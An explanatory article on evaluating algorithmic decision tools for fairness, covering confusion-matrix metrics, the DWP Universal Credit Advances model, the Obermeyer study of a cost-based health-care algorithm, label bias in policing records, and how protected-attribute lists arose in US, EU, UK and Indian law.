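# Fairness Metrics and Protected Attributes in Algorithmic Decision Tools: How Context Shapes the Evaluation

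## What a fairness evaluation of a decision tool involves

A decision tool is software that scores or classifies people to inform or make a decision about them. Public bodies and companies use these tools to help decide whose benefit claim to check, which patients to treat first, whom to hire and who gets a loan. A fairness evaluation compares a tool's results across groups. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, that law or policy restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. The evaluator counts how often the tool selected people in each group and how often those selections were correct, then judges whether the differences between groups are acceptable.

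*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (Tolan, 2018), a working paper from the European Commission's science service, reports that research on algorithmic fairness has grown rapidly since 2012. The arithmetic in a fairness evaluation is simple enough for a spreadsheet. The hard part is deciding beforehand what counts as a right answer, which people belong in which group, and how large a difference between groups to tolerate.

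### From records to a decision

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a decision tool on requests for benefit advances since around 2022, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. People who claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for those on a low income or out of work, have to wait for their first payment and can ask for part of it early. Some of these requests are fraudulent. DWP used to require every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. It now uses software called the Advances model to help pick the requests that deserve a closer look.

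DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's public register of algorithms, sets out the steps. The model takes in records, in this case live data from the claim, and produces a score, which is the estimated probability that the request is fraudulent. It learned to do this from past requests and their outcomes. DWP flags any request that scores above a cut-off, called the threshold, and sends it to a member of staff, who looks at the available information and approves or refuses payment. The staff member does not see the score or know that the model sent the case, and some control cases are mixed in with the risky ones.

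The threshold is a separate decision from the model. If DWP lowered it, the same scores would lead to more people being flagged, which would catch some more fraud but also stop some more honest claimants. In other tools, a rule replaces the staff member, and a score above the threshold leads directly to a refusal.

A flag can harm claimants even when a person makes the final decision, because they wait while staff check the request. DWP puts the median wait at one extra day for requests that staff go on to approve. Official statements can leave this stage out. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and with what results by protected characteristic. DWP replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no figures. That answer could be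 true even if a tool sends requests to staff for review before payment. The question will come up again with a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) describes a trial of it under way in November 2026, again with staff making all the decisions.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Take an invented benefits office that uses a tool to find claims with errors in them. It has 2,000 applicants, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. Afterwards the office checks every claim, including those without a flag, so it knows which ones really had errors. (Real offices rarely know this.)

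| | Group A, real error | Group A, no error | Group B, real error | Group B, no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 120 | 80 | 240 | 160 |
| No flag | 80 | 720 | 160 | 440 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 400 | 600 |

Statisticians call this layout a confusion matrix. A correct flag is a true positive (TP) and a wrong flag is a false positive (FP). An error the tool misses is a false negative (FN), and a sound claim it leaves alone is a true negative (TN). Every rate below is calculated from these four counts.

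| Measure | What it is | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group that has a real error | (TP + FN) / everyone | 20% | 40% |
| Selection rate | share of the group that the tool flags | (TP + FP) / everyone | 20% | 40% |
| True positive rate | among people with an error, the share that the tool flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | among people without an error, the share that the tool flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 26.7% |
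| Precision | among people with a flag, the share that has an error | TP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 60% |

The base rate describes the applicants and would be the same without the tool. The other measures describe what the tool did to them, and here those measures conflict. In each group, the tool finds 60% of the errors, and 60% of its flags are correct. An office manager could reasonably report that a flag is equally reliable in each group.

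An applicant from group B whose claim is in order would see it differently. Her chance of being flagged is 160 in 600, more than one in four, while a person in group A with an equally clean claim has a chance of one in ten. Group B also gets twice as many flags overall. The manager and the applicant are both reading the same eight numbers correctly, but the manager is using precision, which divides by the number of people flagged, and the applicant is using the false positive rate, which divides by the number of people with nothing wrong in their claims.

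### The choices an evaluator makes

The manager and the applicant agree on what an error is and who is in which group, but in a real evaluation, evaluators have to decide these things too. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the Advances model covering April 2024 to March 2025, is a useful example because it records most of these choices.

DWP had to choose a target outcome, the recorded event or quantity that a tool learns to predict and that the evaluator checks its predictions against. DWP counted a flag as correct if a staff member then refused the payment. A refusal is evidence of fraud, but it is also a human judgement, so if staff wrongly refuse an honest request that the model flagged, the flag still counts as correct. Hiding the score from staff stops them from simply echoing the model, but if they tend to be stricter with one kind of claimant,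 the model would still look more precise for that group.

The choice of groups depended heavily on the data DWP already held. British equality law lists nine protected characteristics, and DWP tested only one of them, age. Universal Credit claimants can answer optional questions about the others, but fewer than 70% of those with a high-risk flag had given a usable answer, and DWP does not analyse a characteristic below that level. It added three groupings from the claim data: nationality (UK or not), whether the claim came from a couple, and whether the claimant had reported an illness. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, covered age, disability, marital status and nationality and found statistically significant disparities for all four. By 2025 DWP was saying that illness and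 couple status could not stand in for disability or marriage, and that nationality was unprotected, although the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality. Researchers have the same problem with their own datasets. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, a 2024 paper, argues that the available information limits what anyone can test and draws attention to the attributes that are easiest to get.

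For each grouping, DWP also chose the largest group as the comparator. For age, this was claimants aged 35 to 44. DWP says this choice does not mean their treatment is the ideal.

A fairness metric is a formula that compares a tool's results across groups or individuals. DWP used two of the many available. One divides a group's selection rate by the comparator's, and the other does the same with precision. DWP published no comparison of false positive rates, the measure on which the benefits office looked worst. To calculate that rate, an evaluator needs to know the truth about both flagged and unflagged people. DWP sends a random sample of low-risk requests to staff, partly to look for missed fraud, so it has some data for an estimate, but the published tables do not break that sample down by group.

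An evaluation also needs a unit of analysis, which is what counts as one case. Some people request an advance more than once, so DWP picked one request at random for each claimant to keep frequent requesters from counting more than others. This suits measuring how the model treats a typical request from each claimant, but is less suited to measuring how many people were flagged at least once over the year, because frequent requesters can be flagged on each request.

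Finally, DWP set a tolerated gap, the largest difference between groups that the evaluator will accept. It called a ratio "notable" if it fell outside 0.80 to 1.25. This range comes from the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that flags a group's selection rate if it is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. Under DWP's limits, the benefits office fails on selection rates, with a ratio of 2.0, and passes on precision, with a ratio of exactly 1.

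Other auditors use the difference between groups' rates instead of the ratio. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) sets the limit at a difference of 0.05, or five percentage points, and under that limit the verdict on a model depended on both the metric and the dataset. The choice between a ratio and a difference can also change the result. A tool that flags 2% of one group and 4% of another has a ratio of 2, far outside DWP's range, but a difference of two percentage points, well within the 0.05 limit. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, state that the acceptable amount of unfairness depends on the legal, ethical or practical setting, and their statistical tests take that amount as given.

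An evaluator who has already seen the benefits office's results can choose to report only precision. To prevent such selective reporting, *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a protocol for auditing insurance prices, requires the auditor to fix the criterion, the protected attribute, the outcome and the tolerated gap before looking at any data.

### What the choices did to one verdict

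Here are some of DWP's results. Each figure is a ratio to the comparator group, so 1 means no difference.

| Group | Comparator | Selection rate ratio | Precision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Age 16 to 24 | Age 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Age 55 to 65 | Age 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 |

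(For claimants aged 66 and over the selection ratio was 49.24, but they made up only 0.1% of the data and DWP advises caution with the figure.)

The results in the row for non-UK nationals closely resemble those for the benefits office. The model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and its flags were about equally reliable for both groups. Precision was slightly lower for non-UK nationals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

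DWP reads the table oddly, though. It says the model should flag a group at a rate in line with the amount of fraud among that group's requests, but in practice it checked whether the two ratios moved in the same direction. Couples had fewer and less precise flags, so DWP classed the result as "good". Non-UK nationals had more flags but no more precise ones, so DWP classed their result as an inconsistency that called for retraining the model.

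Multiplying the two ratios gives a rough idea of how often a flag led to a refusal, per request, compared with the other group. For non-UK nationals the product is about 2.2, close to the 2.27 ratio for flags alone. For couples it is about 0.2, against a flag ratio of 0.83. So flags on non-UK nationals were roughly in proportion to refusals, while flags on couples were about four times as frequent as refusals would support. By DWP's stated aim, the couples' result is the one that needs explaining. This doesn't show that the model is fair on nationality, since a high selection rate or false positive rate may be objectionable however precise the flags are. It does show that "good" in the assessment depends on a rule for interpreting the results that another competent analyst might well have rejected.

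The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", and that it would keep the model running and retrain it.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination occurs when a decision-maker treats a person differently because that person belongs to a protected group. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral leads to different outcomes for different protected groups. Whether such a rule is unlawful depends on further legal tests, including whether it is sufficiently justified.

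The distinction explains how two official findings about the Advances model can both be true. The IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens living in the UK after Brexit, looked into complaints about the model and visited DWP to see confidential material. It closed the case, saying in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it is satisfied that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". Yet the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. A tool can do this without a nationality field if it uses proxy variables, which are inputs that carry information about an attribute without naming it. DWP keeps the model's inputs secret, so outsiders cannot say which ones might be responsible.

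The IMA's assurance about the inputs is mainly relevant to direct discrimination. The IMA also concluded that the EU and associated citizens it protects face no greater risk of disadvantage. Readers cannot check that conclusion against the published figure, because it puts all non-UK nationals in one group.

### What "value-laden" means

Writers on fairness often describe these choices as value-laden. Here, a choice is value-laden if evidence alone cannot settle it and it affects who is made worse off. Once the benefits office has decided what counts as an error, the number of wrong flags is a matter of fact, but whether a gap between 26.7% and 10% is too wide is a value-laden question. Tolan similarly distinguishes bias, a technical term for systematic deviation from a true value, from fairness, which is normative.

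Suppose the benefits office decides to flag 300 people in each group, instead of 200 in group A and 400 in group B. The staff still check 600 cases. But 100 more people in group A are flagged, some of them with nothing wrong, and 100 fewer are flagged in group B, so some errors there go unnoticed. The office can estimate in advance how many more people in group A will be wrongly flagged and how many more errors in group B will be missed. It still has to decide whether the change is a good one, and the burden would fall on different people than before.

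How much each kind of mistake matters also depends on the use. Schenk and Kern (2024) note in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* that missed cases may matter far more than false alarms in one application but not in another, so they prefer a metric suited to the task over plain accuracy. For benefit advances, a missed fraud costs the public money, and a false alarm delays an honest claimant who has asked for money early. DWP told MPs in December 2025 that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, by flagging about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. DWP withholds the scale of the model's use, so outsiders cannot count the honest claimants who waited.

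## The outcome a tool predicts and the records behind it

DWP judged its Advances model by whether staff went on to refuse the payment. Its records include these refusals but often miss fraud. Developers of other decision tools face the same problem, because databases rarely record what a decision is really about, such as medical need, dishonesty or skill at a job. They instead train the tool on a proxy outcome, which is a recorded outcome that stands in for something nobody can observe directly. An evaluator who treats the proxy as the real outcome can miss a large disparity.

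### A tool that predicted cost instead of need

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from dedicated nurses and additional appointment slots. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial decision tools to find the patients with the greatest needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, which outside researchers rarely get. Their main sample was 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, the patient's doctor received a prompt to consider it.

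The tool used a year of insurance claims, without race as an input, to predict a patient's total medical costs for the following year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An evaluator who checked scores against costs would have reported good calibration within groups, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same observed outcome in every group.

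The researchers then compared the same scores with patients' illnesses. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

Both results hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the difference. The researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to Black patients' lower trust in the health system and doctors' different perceptions of them. Whatever the causes, a tool that forecast cost accurately had to rank many Black patients below equally ill White patients.

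The study's best-known finding is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers simulated this by replacing a White patient above the 97th percentile with a Black patient below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, stopping when the two patients at the margin were equally ill. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes 46.5% as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. This is right if the measure is the illness patients turned out to have, but no tool has that information in advance. A tool trained to predict illness would have made a smaller difference.

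The researchers also trained three new tools that differed only in the outcome they predicted, and looked at the patients each one ranked in the top 3%.

| Target outcome | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
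| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

(The cost tool here gives 14.1%, not 17.7%, because the researchers built it on the hospital's own data.)

All three tools predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, but the choice among them nearly doubled the number of Black patients at the top of the list. A developer comparing the tools on accuracy alone would have had little reason to think the choice mattered.

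The choice of target outcome depends partly on a hospital's values. A hospital has a reason to predict total cost if it mainly wants to save money, or illness if it wants to treat the sickest. The table shows who would gain from each choice, but not which aim is right. Evidence can still inform the choice. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care-management programmes don't generally reduce total costs. They work mainly by preventing medical crises, so avoidable cost might have been the better target even for a hospital trying to save money.

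### What followed

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its national data for about 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer then tested a version of the tool that predicted a combination of health and cost but was otherwise unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The researchers described this as a first step, to be improved in a later version.

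Optum, the company that developed the tool, called the study's conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It argued that the cost model is only one of many pieces of information and that the doctor's expertise counts most. The hospital's data give this little support. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within the same score bands would have raised it to 26.9%.

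Regulators reacted quickly. Fierce Healthcare's *New York Insurance Regulator to Probe Optum Algorithm for Racial Bias* (2019) reports that two New York state departments wrote to the head of UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, calling the results unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not". At the federal level, the Biden administration wrote a rule against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", a term that also covers tools with no automation. *SDOH Data as Health Care Data*, a review of US health data law, describes protections in this area as in flux because of litigation and administrative changes. Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (November 2026) advises hospital leaders on what to do as federal requirements narrow, including conducting an equity audit before purchase and adding contract clauses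 that require vendors to be open about their tools.

Researchers have also looked for ways to spot a bad target outcome early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a measure called AEquity on the three target outcomes in the table. With data from 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data, AEquity could help identify which outcome would produce the least bias. This only works if someone has already recorded a better outcome.

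### When records catch one group more than another

Cost was a poor proxy because it measures something other than need. Even when the target outcome is the right kind of event, it can mislead if officials record it more often for one group than for another.

An invented city has two districts of 1,000 people each, and in each district 300 people commit a certain offence in a year. Police patrol the north lightly and record 60% of the offenders there, while they patrol the south heavily and record 90%. They record no innocent people. A tool predicts the police record perfectly.

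| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People who committed the offence | 300 | 300 |
| People with a police record for it, all of whom the tool flags | 180 | 270 |
| True positive rate, judged by the record | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, judged by the record | 0% | 0% |
| True positive rate, judged by the offence | 60% | 90% |
| Offenders the tool misses | 120 | 30 |

The two districts have the same crime rate, but the police data show base rates of 27% in the south and 18% in the north. The tool flags the same percentages and makes no mistakes in either district when judged by those records. An evaluator working from the police data would therefore find no disparity in the tool's errors and conclude that the south has more crime. The evaluator cannot discover the mistake from the police data, because the 150 missing offenders are not in it, and needs an outside source, such as an anonymous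 survey, to estimate how much each district's record leaves out.

Who this harms depends on what a flag does. If it leads to a search or a night in jail, offenders in the south are punished more often for the same conduct. If the 300 people in each district instead had an untreated illness and a flag led to treatment, those in the north would go untreated more often.

The same distortion would affect the probabilities that a real tool gives. If two people each had a 30% chance of offending, the one in the north would get a score of 18% and the one in the south 27%, and both scores would be perfectly calibrated to the record.

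Arrest records can be a poor measure of who commits crimes. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that developers often train tools meant to predict reoffending on re-arrests. Yet research has found racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that Black and White people commit at similar rates. Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) ran a published predictive-policing algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although they estimated from a national survey that both groups used drugs at roughly the same rate.

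Some developers respond by predicting only arrests for violent crime, which police are thought to record more evenly. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this assumption in 2021 using police data on violent offences from 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. They found racial disparities in the chance that an offence led to an arrest, but the size and even the direction of the gap depended on the circumstances of the crime. Arrest rates also varied widely between places. So an evaluator can't assume that arrests measure violent offending without bias, or that any bias always disadvantages the same group.

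Researchers also test new fairness methods on datasets built from these records. The most popular one comes from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Matias Barenstein found in 2019 that ProPublica had applied a two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. The mistake raised the two-year reoffending rate in the data from about 36% to about 45%. Michelle Bao and colleagues argued in 2021 that datasets built from such risk assessments contain so many measurement errors and biases that they make poor benchmarks. A method that equalises error rates on these datasets may be equalising errors in predicting arrests and clerical mistakes rather than reoffending.

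Medical records have similar faults. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. Their accuracy varies between racial groups because of differences in skin characteristics, so even a complete set of readings can be less accurate for one group than for another.

Adding more inputs can make a tool worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a 2024 paper, advises against using an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it rises with the proxy outcome but falls with the true one, or the reverse. Location is likely to be such an input where police patrol unevenly. In the invented city, a person's district helps to predict who has a police record but does not help to predict who offended. Dropping it would make the tool look less accurate when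 tested against police records, but people with the same chance of offending would no longer get different scores because of where they live.

### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

A lender must make a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay it, and a judge must release a defendant before the court can find out whether he stays out of trouble. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The records contain outcomes only for people whom an earlier decision selected, and that decision was not random.

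Suppose 100 young defendants look identical in a court's database. The judge can also see whether a defendant's family has come to court, which the database does not record, and releases the 60 whose families are there. Of these, 12 (20%) commit a new offence. Had the judge released the other 40 as well, 20 of them (50%) would have done so. The rate for the whole group would then have been 32%, but a tool trained only on the released defendants will give all 100 a score of 20%.

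The error can differ between groups. If judges release Black defendants only when they look very safe but apply a looser standard to White defendants, the released Black defendants will be unusually low-risk. The data will then understate the risk for Black defendants as a whole by more than it does for White defendants. Unequal arrests distort the data in the opposite direction, and nobody can tell from the court's data alone which distortion is larger.

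Benefits agencies have the same problem. Amsterdam trained its welfare-fraud tool on past investigations, so it had no outcomes for people it had never investigated. The most direct remedy is to check some people the tool would not flag, as DWP does when it sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests. This isn't always possible, since few courts would release defendants at random to collect this data.

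### Feedback

Once a tool is in use, its decisions help create the records that developers will use to retrain it. In the invented city, the south has 270 of the 450 police records, or 60%. Suppose the city now allocates patrols in proportion to the previous year's records, and police record offenders in proportion to the patrols. The south gets 60% of the patrols, so police again record 90% of offenders there and 60% of those in the north. The next year's records are the same as before, with 270 in the south and 180 in the north. If the city keeps allocating patrols this way, the data will seem to confirm every year that the south needs more police than the north.

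The result depends on how the city first split its patrols. If the split had been even, police would have recorded 225 offenders in each district, and the split would have stayed even. If the city instead sent every patrol to the district with the most recorded offenders, police would soon record no crime in the north. Lum and Isaac simulated a feedback effect in Oakland by assuming that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm then rated crime as more likely in the places it had already picked.

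Feedback can have the opposite effect in medicine. A care-management programme that works makes its patients healthier, so their later records could suggest that they never needed a place. Obermeyer and colleagues had to rule out a large effect of this kind before using patients' health to judge the scores.

### People with no record

Some people are absent from the data. The care-management study covered insured patients with a primary care doctor, so its results do not extend to people who have neither insurance nor a primary care doctor. These people may have the greatest unmet need, but a tool that uses insurance claims has no data to score them on. An insured patient who avoids doctors will have few claims and diagnoses, and so will appear healthy in the data.

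That also affects the better target outcome, because a chronic condition enters the record only after somebody diagnoses it. If Black patients are less likely to get a diagnosis for the same illness, the real gap in health at a given score was wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. The blood tests and blood pressure readings help because they don't depend on a doctor's opinion, though a patient still has to turn up for them.

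Research can leave groups out as well. The care-management study mainly compared Black and White patients and did not examine combinations of racial and ethnic identities. Runquist finds that evidence on racial bias in US health care AI is deepest for Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

### Questions to ask of a target outcome

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't see, such as intelligence or satisfaction. The central issue is construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the thing it is meant to measure (the construct). Coston and colleagues apply this idea to decision tools and argue that validity comes before fairness, because it is hard to judge whether a tool treats people fairly without knowing what it predicts. They describe several aspects of construct validity, and each raises a question about using medical cost to measure medical need.

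| Aspect | Question | Answer for cost |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look like the right thing? | Yes. Sicker patients generally cost more. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Broadly, for all patients together. At equal illness, though, Black patients cost less. |
| Discriminant validity | Is it unrelated to things it should have nothing to do with? | No. Cost also reflects how easily a patient can get care. |
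| Predictive validity | Does it forecast related events later on? | Fairly well. The top 3% by predicted cost had 18.7% of all avoidable costs, against 21.5% for a tool trained on avoidable costs. |

Passing one of these tests proves little, because face validity is a very weak requirement and agreement between two measures means less if both have the same flaw. Developers can still use the tests to argue for a proxy. The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts removal from home, and its developers pointed out that high scores were also associated with later hospital visits for injuries.

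*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable measure and cleared the tool. This is plausible for a check that pools all patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with something very close to an ordinary convergent test, by comparing cost with other measures of health separately for each race. Conventional checks work well enough if the evaluator runs them within each group.

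Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit begun after an institution has picked its objective "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They want auditors to name the proxies, explain why those proxies represent the underlying goal, and report who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered.

### Is a flawed target still better than human judgement?

People who favour these tools can accept all of this and still reasonably argue that a tool with an imperfect target outcome could make better decisions than doctors, judges and caseworkers. These professionals can't observe need or future crime either, and they rely on the same flawed records while adding their own inconsistencies and prejudices.

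In the care-management study, the patients who enrolled made up 1.3% of the sample and had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. If the same number of places had gone to the patients with the highest predicted cost, those patients would have had 4.7% of the conditions. A tool acting alone would therefore have found more illness than the hospital's existing process, even with the wrong target, but the Black share of places would have fallen from 19.2% to 17.2%. If the tool had predicted illness instead, the selected patients would have had 7.6% of the conditions, and 29.2% of the places would have gone to Black patients.

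The comparison between doctors and software is imperfect because the doctors had the tool's help, enrolment also depended on eligibility rules, and a doctor may sensibly choose a patient who will benefit over one with more diagnoses. Still, the figures suggest that "better than the current process" is a weak standard. A hospital that required nothing more would have kept the cost model and missed a much larger improvement.

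A proper test would give people and the tool the same cases and the same number of places. It would judge both by the best available measure of the real goal, preferably one the tool was not trained to predict, and report results for each group. It would also need to account for the outcomes nobody sees. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues did much of this in a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City. Cases there reach judges more or less by chance, and some judges release more people than others. The researchers used the lenient judges' cases to estimate what would have happened if defendants jailed by stricter judges had been released. They calculated that a tool could cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

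That result is persuasive partly because the tool predicts failure to appear, which the court observes directly, so the record closely matches the event the judge is trying to prevent. A similar result for re-arrest would be much weaker evidence, because a tool could beat judges just by better predicting whom the police will arrest.

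## Why some attributes are protected and others are not

After choosing a target outcome, an evaluator must decide which groups to compare. The care-management study compared Black and White patients, and DWP compared age groups. Evaluators rarely check whether a tool treats left-handed people worse. Most take their groups from a legal list of protected attributes. These lists differ between countries because legislators wrote them in response to particular wrongs, often after years of campaigning by the people who had suffered them.

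### Where the lists come from

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 was a response to racial segregation. Its chapter on employment covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Howard Smith, a Virginia congressman who opposed the bill, proposed adding sex late in the House debate, and historians still disagree about whether he meant to defeat the bill. Congress left age out and asked the Secretary of Labor to study age discrimination. Three years later it passed a separate law that protects only workers aged 40 and over.

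Credit law grew out of a different complaint, that lenders in the early 1970s often discounted a wife's income or refused to lend to her without her husband's signature. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 therefore covered only sex and marital status at first. Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance in 1976. Protection for disabled people did not extend to most private employers and businesses until the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990.

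European equality law began with the 1957 treaty that founded the common market. The treaty required equal pay for men and women, partly because France already had such a rule and feared cheaper competition from countries without one. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, is much broader. It bans discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. It also names language, property, birth, genetic features and political opinion, which many equality statutes leave out.

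The UK's Equality Act 2010 merged laws that had built up over four decades. Its closed list has nine protected characteristics: race, sex, sexual orientation, religion or belief, disability, age, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership.

India's 1950 constitution bars discrimination based on caste, as well as religion, race, sex and place of birth. Castes are ranked social groups that people are born into and traditionally marry within. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, was a Dalit, a member of the communities that higher castes treated as untouchable. The constitution abolishes untouchability. It also permits reservations, which are quotas in public jobs, education and legislatures for groups disadvantaged by the caste system.

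### What one list protects and another omits

| Attribute | US lending law | EU Charter, Article 21 | UK Equality Act | Indian constitution, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disability | Yes, for home loans | Yes | Yes | No (a separate statute covers it) |
| Nationality | National origin only | Yes, within the scope of the EU treaties | Yes, as part of race | No |
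| Language | No | Yes | No | No |
| Poverty | Only income from public assistance | Yes, as "property" | No | Only through quotas |
| Caste | No | Not by name | Not by name | Yes |

Nationality causes the most confusion. DWP was wrong to call it unprotected in Britain, but an American official would have had a stronger case, because the US Supreme Court held in 1973 that the ban on national-origin discrimination in employment does not cover citizenship. The EU directive on race also excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. For consumer credit, however, *Fair Enough?*, by Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, reports that the European Commission proposed to ban discrimination by nationality or place of residence. The EU adopted the revised consumer credit directive in 2023.

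Few statutes protect poor people as such. A lender could hardly work if it had to ignore income, and a benefits office uses income to decide who qualifies. Some places offer partial protection. Quebec protects "social condition". Since 2019 India has allowed a quota of up to 10% for poorer households that the caste-based quotas do not cover. The UK's Equality Act contains a duty on public bodies to consider socio-economic disadvantage, but successive governments left it unused in England for more than a decade.

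The 2024 paper *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* compared eight legal sources: six human rights documents from around the world, US fair-lending law and EU law on hiring. All eight protect race and religion. All six human rights documents list language, and five list wealth in some form ("fortune" in the African Charter), but neither the lending rules nor the hiring rules cover language or wealth in general. Both the lending and hiring rules cover sexual orientation, but the EU Charter is the only human rights document of the six that does.

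A broad declaration can also cover more than the law protects in practice. Regoli and colleagues report that four EU equality directives protect race in employment, education, healthcare, social protection, and goods and services, but protect religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only in employment. A bank that scores loan applicants by religion therefore breaks none of these directives, though it may well break national law or the newer credit rules. Regoli and colleagues conclude that evaluators have no agreed criterion for deciding which attributes to test.

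### Four accounts of what deserves protection

Philosophers and judges have looked for a principle behind the lists. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, reviews many of their attempts.

The most familiar explanation is immutability, the principle that people should not be disadvantaged for traits they cannot change. In 1973 Justice William Brennan wrote that sex, like race, is an accident of birth, and that burdening people for it conflicts with the idea that they should answer only for what they have done. This explains the protection of race better than that of religion, which people can change. Jessica Clarke argued in *Against Immutability* (2015) that the principle fails people whose traits are open to change. Nobody should have to give up a faith or avoid pregnancy to get a job. Patrick Shin objects that the principle also covers too much, since a choir may reject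 people who were born unable to sing. Judges can extend the principle to traits that it would be unreasonable to ask someone to change, but they then need another principle to decide what is unreasonable.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues instead that discrimination concerns socially salient groups, meaning groups whose perceived membership matters to how people interact across a wide range of settings. This explains why race counts and eye colour doesn't. Benjamin Eidelson objects that an employer who hires by eye colour is still discriminating, even if nobody else cares about eye colour. He also points to the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops employers and health insurers from using genetic predispositions. People with a risky gene variant are not a recognised social group, and many do not know they have it. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that his account leaves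 them out, which seems a serious drawback.

Other writers start from history. Owen Fiss argued in 1976 that the equal protection clause of the US constitution should stop the state from worsening the position of groups that have long been disadvantaged. Shin holds that the groups on the lists share only a record of unjust treatment. This reasoning is hard to apply to new victims, such as people with HIV in 1985, who had almost no such record.

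Tarunabh Khaitan asks whether a group's disadvantage is likely to last, is substantial, and extends across several areas of life. A long history of disadvantage is then good evidence but not a requirement. Iyiola Solanke replaces history with stigma and offers ten questions, including whether society uses the label, whether the person can wish it away, and whether it blocks access to important resources. Under her test, overweight people or people with tattoos could gain protection. A group such as divorced people could also lose it once attitudes have changed.

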